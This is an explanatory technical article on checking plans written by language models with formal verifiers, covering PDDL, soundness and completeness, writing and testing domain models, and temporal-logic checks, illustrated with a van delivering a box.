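# Checking plans written by language models with explicit verifiers: what the checks guarantee and where they fail

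## What a plan verifier checks and what it can promise

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. Traditional planning programs search for this sequence using a formal description of the possible actions. In recent years, researchers have also used large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, to write plans directly. An LLM can take a task in ordinary language, but the way it produces a plan does not ensure that the plan works. A plan verifier, or checker, is a separate program that tests a proposed plan against explicit rules and accepts or rejects it.

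LLMs used to plan badly. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, reported that only about 12% of the plans from GPT-4, then the best LLM, ran without error and reached the goal. Newer LLMs plan much better. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, in the 2026 version of *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, wrote 360 new and much harder tasks, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of them, against 234 for the strongest conventional planning program. But they counted only plans that passed an automatic check, and Gemini produced no such plan for the other 115 tasks. The related-work review in *LeanPlan* (2026) also concludes that plans from the newest LLMs still need external validation. How much that validation proves depends on who wrote the rules and how well.

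### Tasks, plans and PDDL

Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, use the standard definition from classical planning, where every action has exactly one outcome. A planning task is a tuple

Π = ⟨S, A, γ, s₀, G⟩

in which S is the set of possible states, A the set of actions, s₀ the start state and G the set of states that meet the goal. The transition function γ takes a state and an action and gives the next state. For some pairs it gives nothing, which means that the action is impossible in that state.

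A plan is a finite sequence of actions a₁, …, a_T. It is executable if a₁ is possible in s₀ and each later action is possible in the state left by the one before it. It is valid if it is executable and its final state is in G. Many executable plans don't reach the goal. When Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues gave 40 solvable tasks to Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a small and now old LLM, 18 of its plans were executable and only 10 reached the goal.

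Nobody can list all the states of a realistic task one by one, so planning researchers describe them indirectly. Their standard notation is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which Drew McDermott released in 1998 and which Fox and Long (2003), in *PDDL2.1*, extended to cover time and quantities. In its basic form a state is a set of facts, and any fact missing from the set counts as false. Each action has a precondition, which must be true for the action to be possible, and an effect, which lists the facts that the action makes true or false. If Add(a) and Del(a) are those two lists for action a, then carrying out a in state s gives

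s′ = (s \ Del(a)) ∪ Add(a)

and everything the lists leave out stays as it was.

A domain model is a written description of the possible actions, including what each requires and what each changes. Fox and Long give the example of a vehicle that burns fuel. To drive from one town to another, the vehicle must be in the first town, the second town must be accessible from the first, and the tank must hold at least one level of fuel. Afterwards, the vehicle is in the second town and its fuel is one level lower. PDDL keeps the domain model separate from the details of a task (which vehicles and towns there are, where each vehicle starts, and what the goal is), so one model can serve many tasks.

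### A van, a box and a charger

The running example is a van that must take a box from a depot to a clinic and return. The van and the box start at the depot, with the van charged. One charge lasts a one-way trip, and the clinic has a charger.

| Action | Precondition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| load | the box and the van are in the same place | the box is in the van |
| drive | the van is charged | the van is in the other place, and its charge is gone |
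| unload | the box is in the van | the box is out of the van, in the place where the van stands |
| charge | the van is in a place with a charger | the van is charged |

Plan A is load, drive, unload, drive. Plan B adds a charge step before the second drive. When carried out, Plan A strands the van at the clinic, while Plan B brings it home. The table shows how the actions actually work; later sections change the written rules.

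### Planner, verifier, LLM judge and simulator

Given the van task, a planner has to pick one sequence of actions out of all the possible ones. A conventional planner searches systematically, while an LLM writes out a candidate plan.

A verifier only has to follow one finished plan, which is much less work than finding a plan. According to *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning* (2022), the main reason to trust a checked plan is that the checker should be simple software, easier to inspect than the planner and so less likely to contain mistakes. The argument works just as well when the planner is an LLM, whose workings nobody can inspect in that sense.

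An LLM judge is a language model asked whether a plan is good. Its answer may well be right, but it isn't guaranteed to be. *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents* (2025) tests four LLMs on finding faulty actions in plans for household chores. When one of them, DeepSeek-R1, flagged an action, it was right 98–100% of the time, but it flagged only 62–68% of the faulty actions. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) compares an LLM judge's verdicts with the researchers' own, which matched on 41 of 50 checks of individual steps and 43 of 50 final results. The researchers call this a high rate of agreement. It probably is for scoring a benchmark, but disagreement on one final result in seven is a lot when deciding whether to send out a van.

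Better LLMs should make better judges, but there are theoretical reasons to doubt that training alone will turn them into verifiers. In *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans*, Sarrof, Du and colleagues (2026) asked whether a transformer, the type of neural network behind current LLMs, can learn from short plans to check arbitrarily long ones. They proved that it can for a large class of domains, including those where every listed effect of an action changes something whenever the action is taken. In these domains, each fact alternates between true and false, so counting the actions that make it true and those that make it false is enough to determine whether it currently holds.

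Counting fails in domains where actions can have redundant effects. Suppose the van charges twice in a row and then drives once. Subtracting one trip from two charges suggests that one charge is left, but the second charge added nothing, so the battery is empty. The checker has to track which action last changed the fact. Sarrof and colleagues proved that for some domains of this kind, the checking task falls outside the class of problems on which transformers are known to generalise to longer inputs, and they do not expect transformers to learn it. Their theorem applies to a network that reads a plan and answers directly. It does not cover an LLM that writes a checking program and runs it, but in that case the program is the verifier.

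A simulator carries out a plan in an artificial world and shows what happens. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues built one that holds a current state, updates it as each action is carried out, and ends the run at the first impossible action. A simulator can do a verifier's job, and theirs is close to being a verifier because it tests each new action by passing the whole sequence so far through a plan checker. More elaborate simulators include physics or moving obstacles. All of them still need a written description of the world. Kambhampati and colleagues remark that a simulator can replace the verifier, but someone has to write the simulator too.

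### Soundness and completeness

Soundness and completeness are logicians' terms for what a procedure can guarantee. Both apply to the checker and to the whole system around it, but with different results.

A checker is sound if it accepts only valid plans, and complete if it accepts every valid plan. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that rejects everything is sound. Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018), in *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, built a checker that is both sound and complete. They used a theorem prover, a program that confirms each step of a mathematical proof, to prove that the checker accepts if and only if the task is well-formed and the plan is valid. They also found that VAL, a widely used checker for PDDL, accepted some incorrect plans, which is a reason to want such a proof.

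Some designs give up completeness on purpose. In *Active Epistemic Control for Query-Efficient Verified Planning* (2026), the checker may infer new facts from known ones, using rules that never yield a falsehood but may miss some truths. When the rules miss one, the system asks for more information or rejects a plan that would have passed. This takes more time but does not cause the system to accept a bad plan.

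A system that combines an LLM with a checker is sound if every plan it returns is valid, and complete if it finds a valid plan whenever one exists. Corrêa and colleagues point out that an LLM by itself is neither. Adding a sound checker makes the system sound, because invalid plans are discarded, but doesn't make it complete. Kambhampati and colleagues say the same of their LLM-Modulo framework, in which an LLM proposes plans and outside critics test them. The system is sound if its critics are, but its completeness depends on whether the LLM ever proposes a valid plan. If the LLM never proposes charging the van at the clinic and keeps returning Plan A, even a perfect checker can only keep rejecting it.

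All of these definitions use the word "valid", and a plan is valid only according to some domain model. Call the domain model M. A checker is sound relative to M if

accepted ⇒ valid in M

and sound in the world if

accepted ⇒ succeeds when someone carries it out.

We can infer that a plan will succeed in the world from its validity in the model M only if we also assume that every plan valid in M succeeds in the world. A proof about the checker can't establish this assumption, because it covers only M and the program. Kambhampati and colleagues limit their claim to the model, describing a plan that has passed VAL as "guaranteed correct by its model". When the assumption is false, the checker can pass a plan that would fail in the world, which is a false acceptance. If the written rules are stricter than reality, it can also reject a plan that would have worked, which is a false rejection.

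The gap shows up in a puzzle from Sarrof and colleagues, in which a robot carries balls between rooms. Picking up a heavy ball or dropping any ball drains its battery, and moving to another room recharges it. In their sample solution, the robot goes to the next room and back just to recharge. The plan is valid under these rules, so a sound checker must accept it, but it would make no sense for a real robot, whose battery drains as it drives. The puzzle was never meant to describe real robots, and the checker is working correctly when it applies unrealistic rules exactly as it applies realistic ones.

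The meaning of the planning language is open to interpretation. Howey, Long and Fox (2004) note in *VAL* that even a planner with a soundness proof is sound only relative to its developers' interpretation of the language. Two such planners can therefore differ on which plans are valid, which is one reason to have a common checker.

### Where a guarantee can break

A correct check can lose its value at three points between what a person wants done and what a van does on the road.

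First, someone has to turn a requirement into formal statements, and those statements may not say what the person meant. If the written goal for the van is only that the box be at the clinic, then load, drive, unload is a valid plan, even though the van never comes back. Engineers have long distinguished verification from validation. Cesta, Finzi and colleagues (2010), in *Validation and verification issues in a timeline-based planning system*, describe verification as asking whether a system meets its stated requirements, and validation as asking whether the formal description captures what the human experts know and want. They worked on a planner for Mars Express, a European spacecraft in orbit around Mars. The mission needed its contact windows with Earth to be "as regular as possible", which was written as about one every 20 hours. A checker can test a plan against the 20-hour figure,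 but it can't test whether that figure captures what the mission needed.

LLMs now do some of this translation. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) have LLMs turn a description in ordinary language into PDDL and repair it over several rounds, with no human involved. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues instead had an LLM write prose descriptions from existing PDDL. They compared the descriptions with the PDDL by hand and still would not rule out a remaining error. Such an error matters because the verifier checks the plan against the PDDL, while the LLM plans from the prose.

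A guarantee can also fail if the plan the checker tests differs from the plan the LLM wrote. LLMs write text, while checkers need actions in a fixed format, so a program has to convert one into the other. *LexiCon* (Mantenoglou, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) replaces any action that is not in the right format with the closest one in the domain, measured by edit distance, the number of single-letter changes needed to turn one string into another. That is reasonable for a benchmark, but it could go wrong for the van. If an LLM wrote "upload" for putting the box on board, the program would choose "unload", which is one letter away, over "load", which is two away. The checker would then give a correct verdict on a plan the LLM did not propose. Kambhampati and colleagues let an LLM do the conversion. Abdulaziz and Lammich proved their checker correct, but they had to leave the program that reads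 the input files outside the proof and trust it. Errors can also enter after the check. La Malfa and colleagues use an LLM to put the finished plan into ordinary language, so anyone who follows that version relies on a translation made after the formal work was over.

The last step is from the domain model to the world. The rules may match what their author intended and still be wrong, because the author was mistaken or left something out. Fox and Long concede that "any model of physical systems makes simplifying assumptions", so some mismatch is normal. Most of it is harmless; the van's colour, for example, does not affect the delivery. A domain model that lacks a real precondition, effect, action or fact is called incomplete, and whether the omission matters depends on the plan. Plan A, for example, would work for a van whose battery lasted two trips.

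## Writing down the rules that a plan must obey

Someone has to write the rules before a verifier can check anything. The work starts with a plain list of requirements. For the van, the clinic's manager might write:

1. The box ends up at the clinic, and the van ends up back at the depot.
2. The van never sets off without a charge.
3. The whole trip takes at most three hours.
4. The van does not leave until a pharmacist has signed for the box.
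5. The van charges only in a slot that it has booked through the clinic's software.
6. Quiet roads are better than busy ones.

The first five are hard constraints, which a plan must satisfy to be correct. The last is a soft constraint, because a plan that sends the van down the busy road can still be correct. *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) makes the same distinction and counts style and personal preference as soft constraints.

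Confusing hard and soft constraints leads to wrong verdicts. If someone writes a preference for a quiet road as a hard constraint, the checker will reject a good plan on the day that road is closed. If someone treats a required signature as a preference, the checker may accept a plan that skips it. Soft constraints belong in a score, which PDDL lets the author define as a metric, a quantity for the planner to minimise or maximise, such as the minutes spent on busy roads.

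### A language for each kind of rule

No single language is convenient for all five hard constraints. Four kinds cover most of what people need.

| Language | Suited to | Example rule for the van |
|---|---|---|
| PDDL | what each action requires and changes | `drive` requires `(charged)` and makes it false |
| Ordinary code | budgets and schedules | `sum(step.minutes for step in plan) <= 180` |
| Temporal logic | order and timing over a whole plan | (¬drive) W signed |
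| Contract | what a software tool needs and delivers | `book_slot(start)` requires a free slot at `start`; afterwards the van holds that slot |

PDDL lets a planner search with the same rules that the checker applies, but it is less convenient for arithmetic because only some planners support the versions that handle quantities.

Rules can be written in ordinary code, which handles sums, dates and look-ups easily and which many more people can read than a formal planning language. Gundawar and colleagues checked travel itineraries this way, with separate pieces of code to test whether the stay in each city had the right length, whether the flights existed, and whether the traveller was in the right city for each event. But a conventional planner can't search with arbitrary code, so people usually use such rules only to test a finished plan.

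Temporal logic describes how facts may follow one another. In the table, ¬ means "not" and W means "weak until", so the formula forbids driving until the pharmacist signs, and forbids it entirely if nobody ever signs. The checker tests the formula against the plan's sequence of actions and states. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 38 studies of LLM agents, which are LLMs that act through software tools or robots, and found that 13 relied on temporal logic. A typical rule is that a user must log in before the agent reads any data. A variant called signal temporal logic adds measured quantities and time limits, so it can express rules like "the battery rises above 20% within half an hour of plugging in".

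The signature rule could also be written in PDDL as an extra precondition of `drive`. That works well for one action, but if the depot later buys a delivery bicycle, someone has to remember to add the same precondition to `cycle`. A temporal rule about the box leaving the depot would cover both actions.

A software contract resembles a PDDL action, with a precondition on a program's input and a postcondition on its output. But a verifier can prove that code meets its contract, as in the programming language Dafny, where programmers write the contract beside the code. Nobody can prove in this way that a battery will run down as its PDDL effect describes.

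### Who writes the rules

Planning experts have traditionally written domain models by hand, and many researchers still recommend this for the action rules. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, use planning to test video games. An expert writes the domain model once and changes it only when the game changes, and software reads the start state directly from the game. The goals still have to be written in PDDL, but there may be hundreds of them, and most of the testers who know which goals they want don't know the language.

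Balyo and colleagues therefore gave the goals to LLMs. They collected 90 goals from employees of their company, more than half of them written by people who had never used PDDL. Half of the goals were impossible to express in the supplied domain model, and the correct answer for those was to say so. Six LLMs from 2025 answered 92% to 96% correctly. The worrying errors were the PDDL goals that each LLM wrote for two to four of the 45 inexpressible requests. If the manager asks for the box to arrive cold and the domain model has no fact about temperature, an LLM may write a goal that covers only the arrival. The checker would then approve a plan with no cooling in it. The LLMs made many more such errors before Balyo and colleagues added to the instructions a list of reasons why a goal might be impossible to express.

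Experts can also correct an LLM's draft instead of writing the rules from scratch. Guan and colleagues took this approach in 2023. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) reports that the LLM in that work used corrections from a validator and human reviewers to improve its domain model. The approach is still sensible, but it takes experts' time, and much of the later work tries to do without them. Checkers in ordinary code are easier to draft. The travel checks that GPT-4 Turbo wrote for Gundawar and colleagues matched the existing ones after small fixes.

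### How often automatic translation keeps the meaning

A PDDL translation parses if it follows PDDL's grammar, is solvable if a planner can find a plan for it, and is semantically correct if it describes the same task as the original text. Dantas and colleagues report that only 24.8% to 34.2% of LLM translations were semantically correct on one benchmark, and they call specification the bottleneck of the field.

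Those numbers come from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024). The lower one is for GPT-4o given no examples, and the higher one is for Gemma 2 27B, a smaller LLM that the researchers fine-tuned on the benchmark's data. Of GPT-4o's translations, 96.1% parsed and 94.4% were solvable, so a test that stopped at solvability would have approved nearly all of them.

To check whether an LLM's file means the same thing as a correct reference file, Zuo and colleagues turn both into graphs of objects and facts. They add to each goal every fact that must be true whenever the goal is reached, then look for a way to match up the objects that makes the graphs identical. They proved that this test is exact, but it works for only three simple domains: stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms and painting floor tiles. The test is also strict, and many of the errors came from LLMs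 declaring object types in domains that have none. Scores rose considerably when the researchers ignored these declarations.

The benchmark also does not test whether LLMs can write correct preconditions and effects. Zuo and colleagues gave each LLM a finished domain model, which already contained them, and asked only for the start state and the goal. Dantas and colleagues nevertheless cite the result as a warning about incorrect preconditions and effects.

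The percentages are also out of date. In 2026, Rosa and colleagues tested newer LLMs on 60 Planetarium problems, with up to two rounds of repair after the first attempt. They also tested 60 problems involving time or numerical quantities. A translation counted as accepted if it parsed, fitted the domain model, gave a valid plan and passed a check by an LLM judge. The table shows the results when each LLM was given one worked example.

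| LLM | Planetarium: accepted | Planetarium: semantically correct | Time and quantities: accepted | Time and quantities: same as reference file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 58% | 42% | 73% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 98% | 97% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 22% |

So the best LLMs have essentially solved this sample of Planetarium. The right-hand columns are harder to interpret because Rosa and colleagues could only test whether a translation matched the reference file apart from the names of objects, and they stress that a correct file can differ from the reference. In a separate test on three ordinary domains, GPT-5.5 matched the reference 67% of the time without an example and 98% with one, which suggests that many of its mismatches were differences in convention. Opus 4.7 improved only from 61% to 67%. For the two stronger LLMs, the true error rate for time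 and quantities is probably well below the 78% to 87% that the last column implies, but nobody has measured it.

All of these texts are also tidier than a real list of requirements. Programs generated much of the wording from PDDL, and Rosa and colleagues point out that this wording stays close to the structure of the answer.

Writing the action rules is harder than writing a start state and a goal. *Text2World* (2025) tested LLMs on hundreds of domains and found that even the best had limited ability. On the same benchmark, *Agent2World* (2025) reports that domain models produced in a single attempt scored 82.8 for textual similarity to the reference but only 45.5 for whether they ran. In *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation* (2026), Oswald, Obolensky and colleagues got further by giving the LLM feedback from plans known to work. With this help,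 GPT-5 mini produced a correct domain model at least once for every domain they tried. In practice, someone would still have to work out which attempt was correct.

The pattern is similar in other formal languages. Dantas and colleagues found that leading LLMs write grammatical temporal logic more than 90% of the time but often miss the intended meaning, and that no study showed LLMs getting the meaning wrong less than 10% of the time on open-ended tasks. The main studies are from 2023 and 2025, so newer LLMs may well do better. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) report similar problems with software specifications in *The proof is in the spec*. In one study, 89.5% of an LLM agent's mathematical statements compiled, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. In another, LLM-written contracts for programs accepted wrong outputs and rejected correct ones, and LLM judges missed a quarter of the faults.

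### Why a file can parse, yield plans and still be wrong

A parser compares a file with the grammar of PDDL, and a planner looks for a plan that works under the rules in the file. Neither has access to the original requirements. Suppose an LLM writes the `drive` action but leaves out the rule that driving uses up the charge. The file parses, a planner finds Plan A, and VAL confirms that Plan A is valid. The planner's success shows only that the rules allow some plan. Leaving out a restriction makes it more likely that they will.

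*PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026) measures how often plans succeed when an LLM writes everything, including the action rules. The system gets a short plain-language description that names the actions but not what they require or change. It writes both PDDL files, runs a parser and a planner on them, and can revise them. The researchers then run the resulting plan in a simulator that the system has never had access to. With DeepSeek v4 Flash as the LLM, the system solved 95 of 106 tasks. The same LLM solved 79 when it reasoned step by step and wrote plans directly instead of writing PDDL files.

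Two of the other 11 tasks ended without a plan, and the plans for the other nine failed in the simulator. So about 9% of the 104 plans failed, even though the planner had derived all of them from the LLM's own rules. One or two of the nine may have failed because of errors by another LLM, which converts each plan into the simulator's format and got about 2% of correct plans wrong. With Gemma 4 31B, a weaker LLM, 31 of 96 plans failed.

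In one of the test domains, a robot arm sorts coloured rings onto pegs. A ring can't come off while another ring sits on top of it, but the description doesn't mention this, and LLMs often wrote rules that allowed it. Laule and colleagues added an LLM judge that reads the plan alongside the original description, without seeing the PDDL, and looks for physical impossibilities like this one. Success in the ring domain rose from 40% to 93%. The LLM judge that Rosa and colleagues used was less useful. It agreed with their own reading in only 13 of 24 cases, and three of the 12 translations it accepted were unfaithful to the text. An LLM judge is useful for flagging possible errors, but its approval is weak evidence that a plan or translation is correct.

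Automatic repair can make the rules less accurate, because it usually aims at getting a plan. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models*, give the example of a delivery task in which the LLM left out the road between two places. No plan exists, the planner's report identifies the gap, and the LLM adds the road. This repair is right only if the road exists, but it has the same effect on the planner either way. Mangannavar, Dugar and colleagues (2026), in *Training the Orchestrator*, built a repair system with 21 specialised components. One proposes extra facts about the start state, and another loosens a rule to cover more kinds of object. These components may well be correcting real mistakes, but the process stops at the first plan that is valid under the rules at that point.

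Rosa and colleagues saw signs of this drift. On three ordinary domains, GPT-4.1 mini's repairs raised the share of accepted translations from 40% to 42%, while the share that matched the reference fell from 67% to 57%. In a mathematical example from Tolmach and Klaus, researchers asked an LLM to formalise the deliberately false step that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the right answer is 45). The LLM declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false statement became provable.

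### Testing the rules before use

Neither a parser nor a planner can detect a wrong rule, so whoever writes the rules has to test them against other knowledge about the world. The most accessible evidence is a set of plans whose outcomes people already know. Here is a PDDL version of the van's `drive` action, with its five conditions and effects numbered.

```
(:action drive
 :parameters (?from ?to)
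 :precondition (and
   (van-at ?from)         ; 1
   (charged))             ; 2
 :effect (and
   (van-at ?to)           ; 3
   (not (van-at ?from))   ; 4
   (not (charged))))      ; 5
```

Plans known to work must pass. Plan B (load, drive, unload, charge, drive) brings the van home, so the checker should accept it. Oswald and colleagues use plans of this kind to guide repairs to the rules. If the checker rejects an action as impossible, either that action has a wrong precondition or an earlier action is missing an effect. If the plan runs to the end without reaching the goal, an effect is probably missing or wrong.

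**The checker must reject plans known to fail.** Working plans can't reveal that the rules are too loose. Deleting line 2 from `drive`, for instance, would never make the checker reject a good plan. Failing plans can come from records of past failures or from removing a step from a working plan. For example, the checker should reject Plan A, which is Plan B without the charging step.

**Deleting each rule in turn shows whether the tests check it.** Software engineers call this mutation testing. The author removes one line, reruns all the test plans and looks for a changed verdict. If no verdict changes, the tests don't check that line, and it could be wrong. The table shows the results for `drive`. It includes another failing plan, Plan C, in which the van loads the box, drives from the depot to the clinic, charges, drives from the depot to the clinic again, unloads, charges and drives back.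 This plan is impossible because the van is already at the clinic when the second trip from the depot should start.

| Line deleted | Plan B (should pass) | Plan A (should fail) | Plan C (should fail) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | passes | fails | fails |
| 1: the van must be at the starting place | passes | fails | **passes** |
| 2: the van must be charged | passes | **passes** | fails |
| 3: the van arrives | **fails** | fails | fails |
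| 4: the van is no longer where it was | passes | fails | **passes** |
| 5: the charge is gone | passes | **passes** | fails |

Wrong verdicts are in bold. With only Plans A and B, the author would notice if line 2, 3 or 5 were missing, but not line 1 or 4. The checker could let a van leave from a place where it isn't, or treat it as being in two places at once, and still give the right answers on both plans. Plan C exposes both faults. The author has to run the same kind of test for `load`, `unload` and `charge`, and for the start state and the goal.

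When a test fails, an LLM can propose a correction, but a person should review it. *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models* (2026) tried such corrections with test runs included in the instructions. One 20-billion-parameter LLM got a perfect score in the floor-tile domain and zero in a domain about a tidying robot.

**Two independent drafts should agree.** Deleting lines can only test rules that somebody wrote. To find a rule that is missing altogether, two people or two different LLMs can each write a domain model from the same requirements, using the same names for actions and facts. A planner then generates plans from each draft, and a checker tests them against the other. Oswald and colleagues use this two-way test to compare an LLM's draft with a correct reference. For two drafts M₁ and M₂, let P₁ and P₂ be the sets of plans generated from each, and let V(M) be all the plans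 that are valid in M. The score is

½ ( |P₁ ∩ V(M₂)| / |P₁| + |P₂ ∩ V(M₁)| / |P₂| )

which is 1 if every plan passes in both drafts and 0 if none does.

Suppose M₁ lacks line 5 and M₂ has it, and the planner generates one short plan from each. Plan A, generated from M₁, fails in M₂, while Plan B, generated from M₂, passes in M₁. The score is ½(0 + 1) = 0.5. The two separate results are more useful to the author than the score, because they show that M₁ allows something that M₂ forbids. They don't show which draft is right, since M₂ might be too strict, but anyone who has driven the van can tell the author whether Plan A gets it home on one charge.

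For software tools, the author can also compare the written rules with the tool itself. Tolmach and Klaus recommend running the formal description and the actual program on the same generated inputs and looking for differences. This test takes little effort and doesn't require a second draft of the rules. Rules that describe a van can be tested this way only by sending the van out on the road.

Agreement between drafts is weaker evidence that the rules are right when the drafts are less independent. Two LLMs given the ring-and-peg description could easily leave out the same unstated rule about stacking. If the manager's list omits the fact that the battery drains faster in winter, both drafts of the van's rules will probably omit it too, and every test plan taken from summer deliveries will still pass.

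## Checking one plan, step by step

Once the rules exist, a short program can test a classical plan against them. It starts with a list of the facts that are true in the written start state, then goes through the plan one action at a time and updates the list.

```
check(domain model M, start state s0, goal G, plan text):
    steps = parse(plan text)
    if parsing fails:
        return "unreadable"
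    s = s0
    for i = 1 to length(steps):
        a = the action in M that matches steps[i]
        if there is no match:
            return "rejected at step i: no such action"
        missing = the preconditions of a that are false in s
        if missing is not empty:
            return "rejected at step i", missing
        s = (s \ Del(a)) ∪ Add(a)
    unmet = the parts of G that are false in s
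    if unmet is not empty:
        return "rejected: goal not reached", unmet
    return "accepted"
```

Parsing turns the text into action names with arguments, such as `drive(depot, clinic)`. Matching finds `drive` in the domain model and fills in its blanks, so that `?from` becomes the depot and `?to` the clinic. If the domain model declares both blanks to be places, `drive(box, clinic)` fails during matching. The update removes facts before it adds any. This order matters for `drive(clinic, clinic)`, which both removes and adds the fact that the van is at the clinic. If the update added facts first, it would then remove that fact and leave the van with no location.

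The program stops at the first impossible action. Kumar and Cohen (2026), in *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-Based Planners*, define the position of that action as

i* = min { i : aᵢ ∉ A(sᵢ) }

where sᵢ is the state just before action aᵢ and A(sᵢ) is the set of actions possible in it. They ignore everything after i*, because an impossible action leaves no defined state in which to test the next one. Later "errors" may simply be consequences of the first.

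### Plan A under two domain models

The goal is to have the box at the clinic and the van at the depot. Plan A is load, drive, unload, drive. The table shows each step under two domain models that differ only in whether `drive` uses up the charge.

| Step | Preconditions | True afterwards, if the rule is missing | True afterwards, if the rule is present |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | | van at depot, box at depot, charged | van at depot, box at depot, charged |
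| 1. load | van and box in the same place | van at depot, box in van, charged | van at depot, box in van, charged |
| 2. drive to the clinic | van at depot, charged | van at clinic, box in van, charged | van at clinic, box in van |
| 3. unload | box in van | van at clinic, box at clinic, charged | van at clinic, box at clinic |
| 4. drive to the depot | van at clinic, charged | van at depot, box at clinic, charged | **rejected: `(charged)` is false** |

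The program rejects Plan A at step 4 and reports the failed precondition if the rule is present. Without the rule, all four actions pass and the last state meets the goal, so the program accepts a plan that would strand the van.

A plan doesn't always need changing at the step where it fails. The van loses its charge at step 2, and it can recharge before or after unloading, as long as it is at the clinic.

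### Why checking is cheaper than planning

For each action, the checker looks up a few preconditions and changes a few facts. If each action has at most k preconditions and effects, checking a plan of T actions takes roughly T × k operations.

A planner must also choose the actions. The van has five: load, unload, charge, and drive in either direction. This gives 5⁵ = 3,125 sequences of five actions and about 95 trillion sequences of 20. Good planners skip nearly all of them, but no known method does so reliably on every task. De Giacomo and Vardi note in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* that deciding whether a classical task has a plan is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of its input.

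Checking a plan takes little computation relative to the plan's length, but plans can be very long. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, moving 20 rings from one peg to another takes at least 1,048,575 moves, and a checker has to go through every one. Plans that an LLM writes out in full are rarely long enough for this to matter.

### Time, continuous change and uncertain outcomes

Simple numbers add little work. If each trip uses 40% of the battery, the checker subtracts 40 and compares the result with the minimum.

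Actions that take time are harder to check, because several can be in progress at once and some conditions must hold throughout. For example, a van might have to stand still during ten minutes of unloading. *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning* sets out a procedure based on Fox and Long's definitions. The checker splits each action into a start and an end, then applies the effects of all the starts and ends in time order. Between one moment and the next, it tests the conditions that must hold throughout any action in progress. Two starts or ends may happen at the same moment only if neither affects a fact that the other requires, and neither makes true what the other makes false.

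Quantities that change continuously are harder again. Howey and colleagues give the example of a condition that must hold at every moment between t = 0 and t = 3:

t⁴ − 3t + 1 > 0

The left-hand side is 1 at the start and 73 at the end, so a checker that looked only at the two ends would accept it, even though the value is −1 at t = 1. Checking the ends is enough when a quantity changes linearly, but for a curve the checker has to find out whether the quantity crosses zero in between, which is difficult in general.

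The checker may also have to work out the curve a quantity follows over time. For example, a car's acceleration determines how its speed changes, and its speed determines how its distance changes, so the checker must solve a system of differential equations. Howey and colleagues proved that every quantity is a polynomial function of time if the rates use only basic arithmetic, never divide by a changing quantity, and no quantity's rate depends on itself, even indirectly. A battery that charges more slowly as it fills breaks the last condition. Their checker can handle some such cases exactly, and they were experimenting with numerical approximation for others. A verdict based on an approximation could be wrong when the battery's charge comes very close to its limit.

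In some domains, things also happen that aren't in the plan. *Modelling Mixed Discrete-Continuous Domains for Planning* (Fox and Long, 2006) introduced PDDL+, a version of the language for domains with both sudden and continuous change. It separates the van's actions from changes that happen by themselves, such as the van cutting out when its battery reaches zero. The plan lists only the van's actions, so the checker has to work out when everything else happens. *Expressive Power of PDDL+* compares working this out to constructing a proof that a plan in the older language would have to supply explicitly.

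Uncertain outcomes multiply the states that a checker has to follow. Suppose the clinic's charger works nine times in ten. After the `charge` action, the checker must continue with two states, one in which the van is charged and one in which it isn't. Plan B now fails if it must work in every case, but passes if a 90% chance of success is enough. Ten actions with two outcomes each can produce 1,024 histories, but many may end in the same state, and the checker can treat those as one.

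Plans with branches need similar treatment, since the checker has to test every path the van might take. A loop such as "try the charger until it works" may repeat any number of times, so the checker can't test every case. It has to prove that each round leaves the van in an acceptable state and, separately, that the loop ends. A plan with such a loop is a program, and checking it requires program verification methods, such as the contracts that the Soteria system checks in agents' programs.

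### Checking a temporal rule with an automaton

The basic algorithm tests each action against the state just before it. A temporal rule may concern actions that are far apart, so the checker has to store some information about earlier actions. A simple way to do this is with a finite automaton, which has a fixed set of modes and switches between them as it reads the plan one action at a time.

Suppose the depot requires that whenever the van loads something, it later unloads. In temporal logic, the rule is

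G(load → F unload)

where G means "at every step" and F means "at this step or a later one". The automaton needs only two modes.

| Current mode | After `load` | After `unload` | After any other action |
|---|---|---|---|
| clear | pending | clear | clear |
| pending | pending | clear | pending |

The automaton starts in "clear", and a plan obeys the rule if the automaton ends in "clear". After each action in Plan A, the automaton is in "pending", "pending", "clear" and "clear", so the plan obeys the rule even though it strands the van. The plan "load, drive, charge, drive" ends in "pending" and breaks the rule because the van returns to the depot with the box still on board.

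De Giacomo and Vardi explain that automata can express every rule this logic can express, and some others. For example, an automaton with two modes can test whether a plan has an even number of steps, which no formula in the logic can do. *Modeling and Testing Multi-Agent Traffic Rules within Interactive Behavior Planning* (2020) uses automata in the same way to test driving trajectories against traffic rules.

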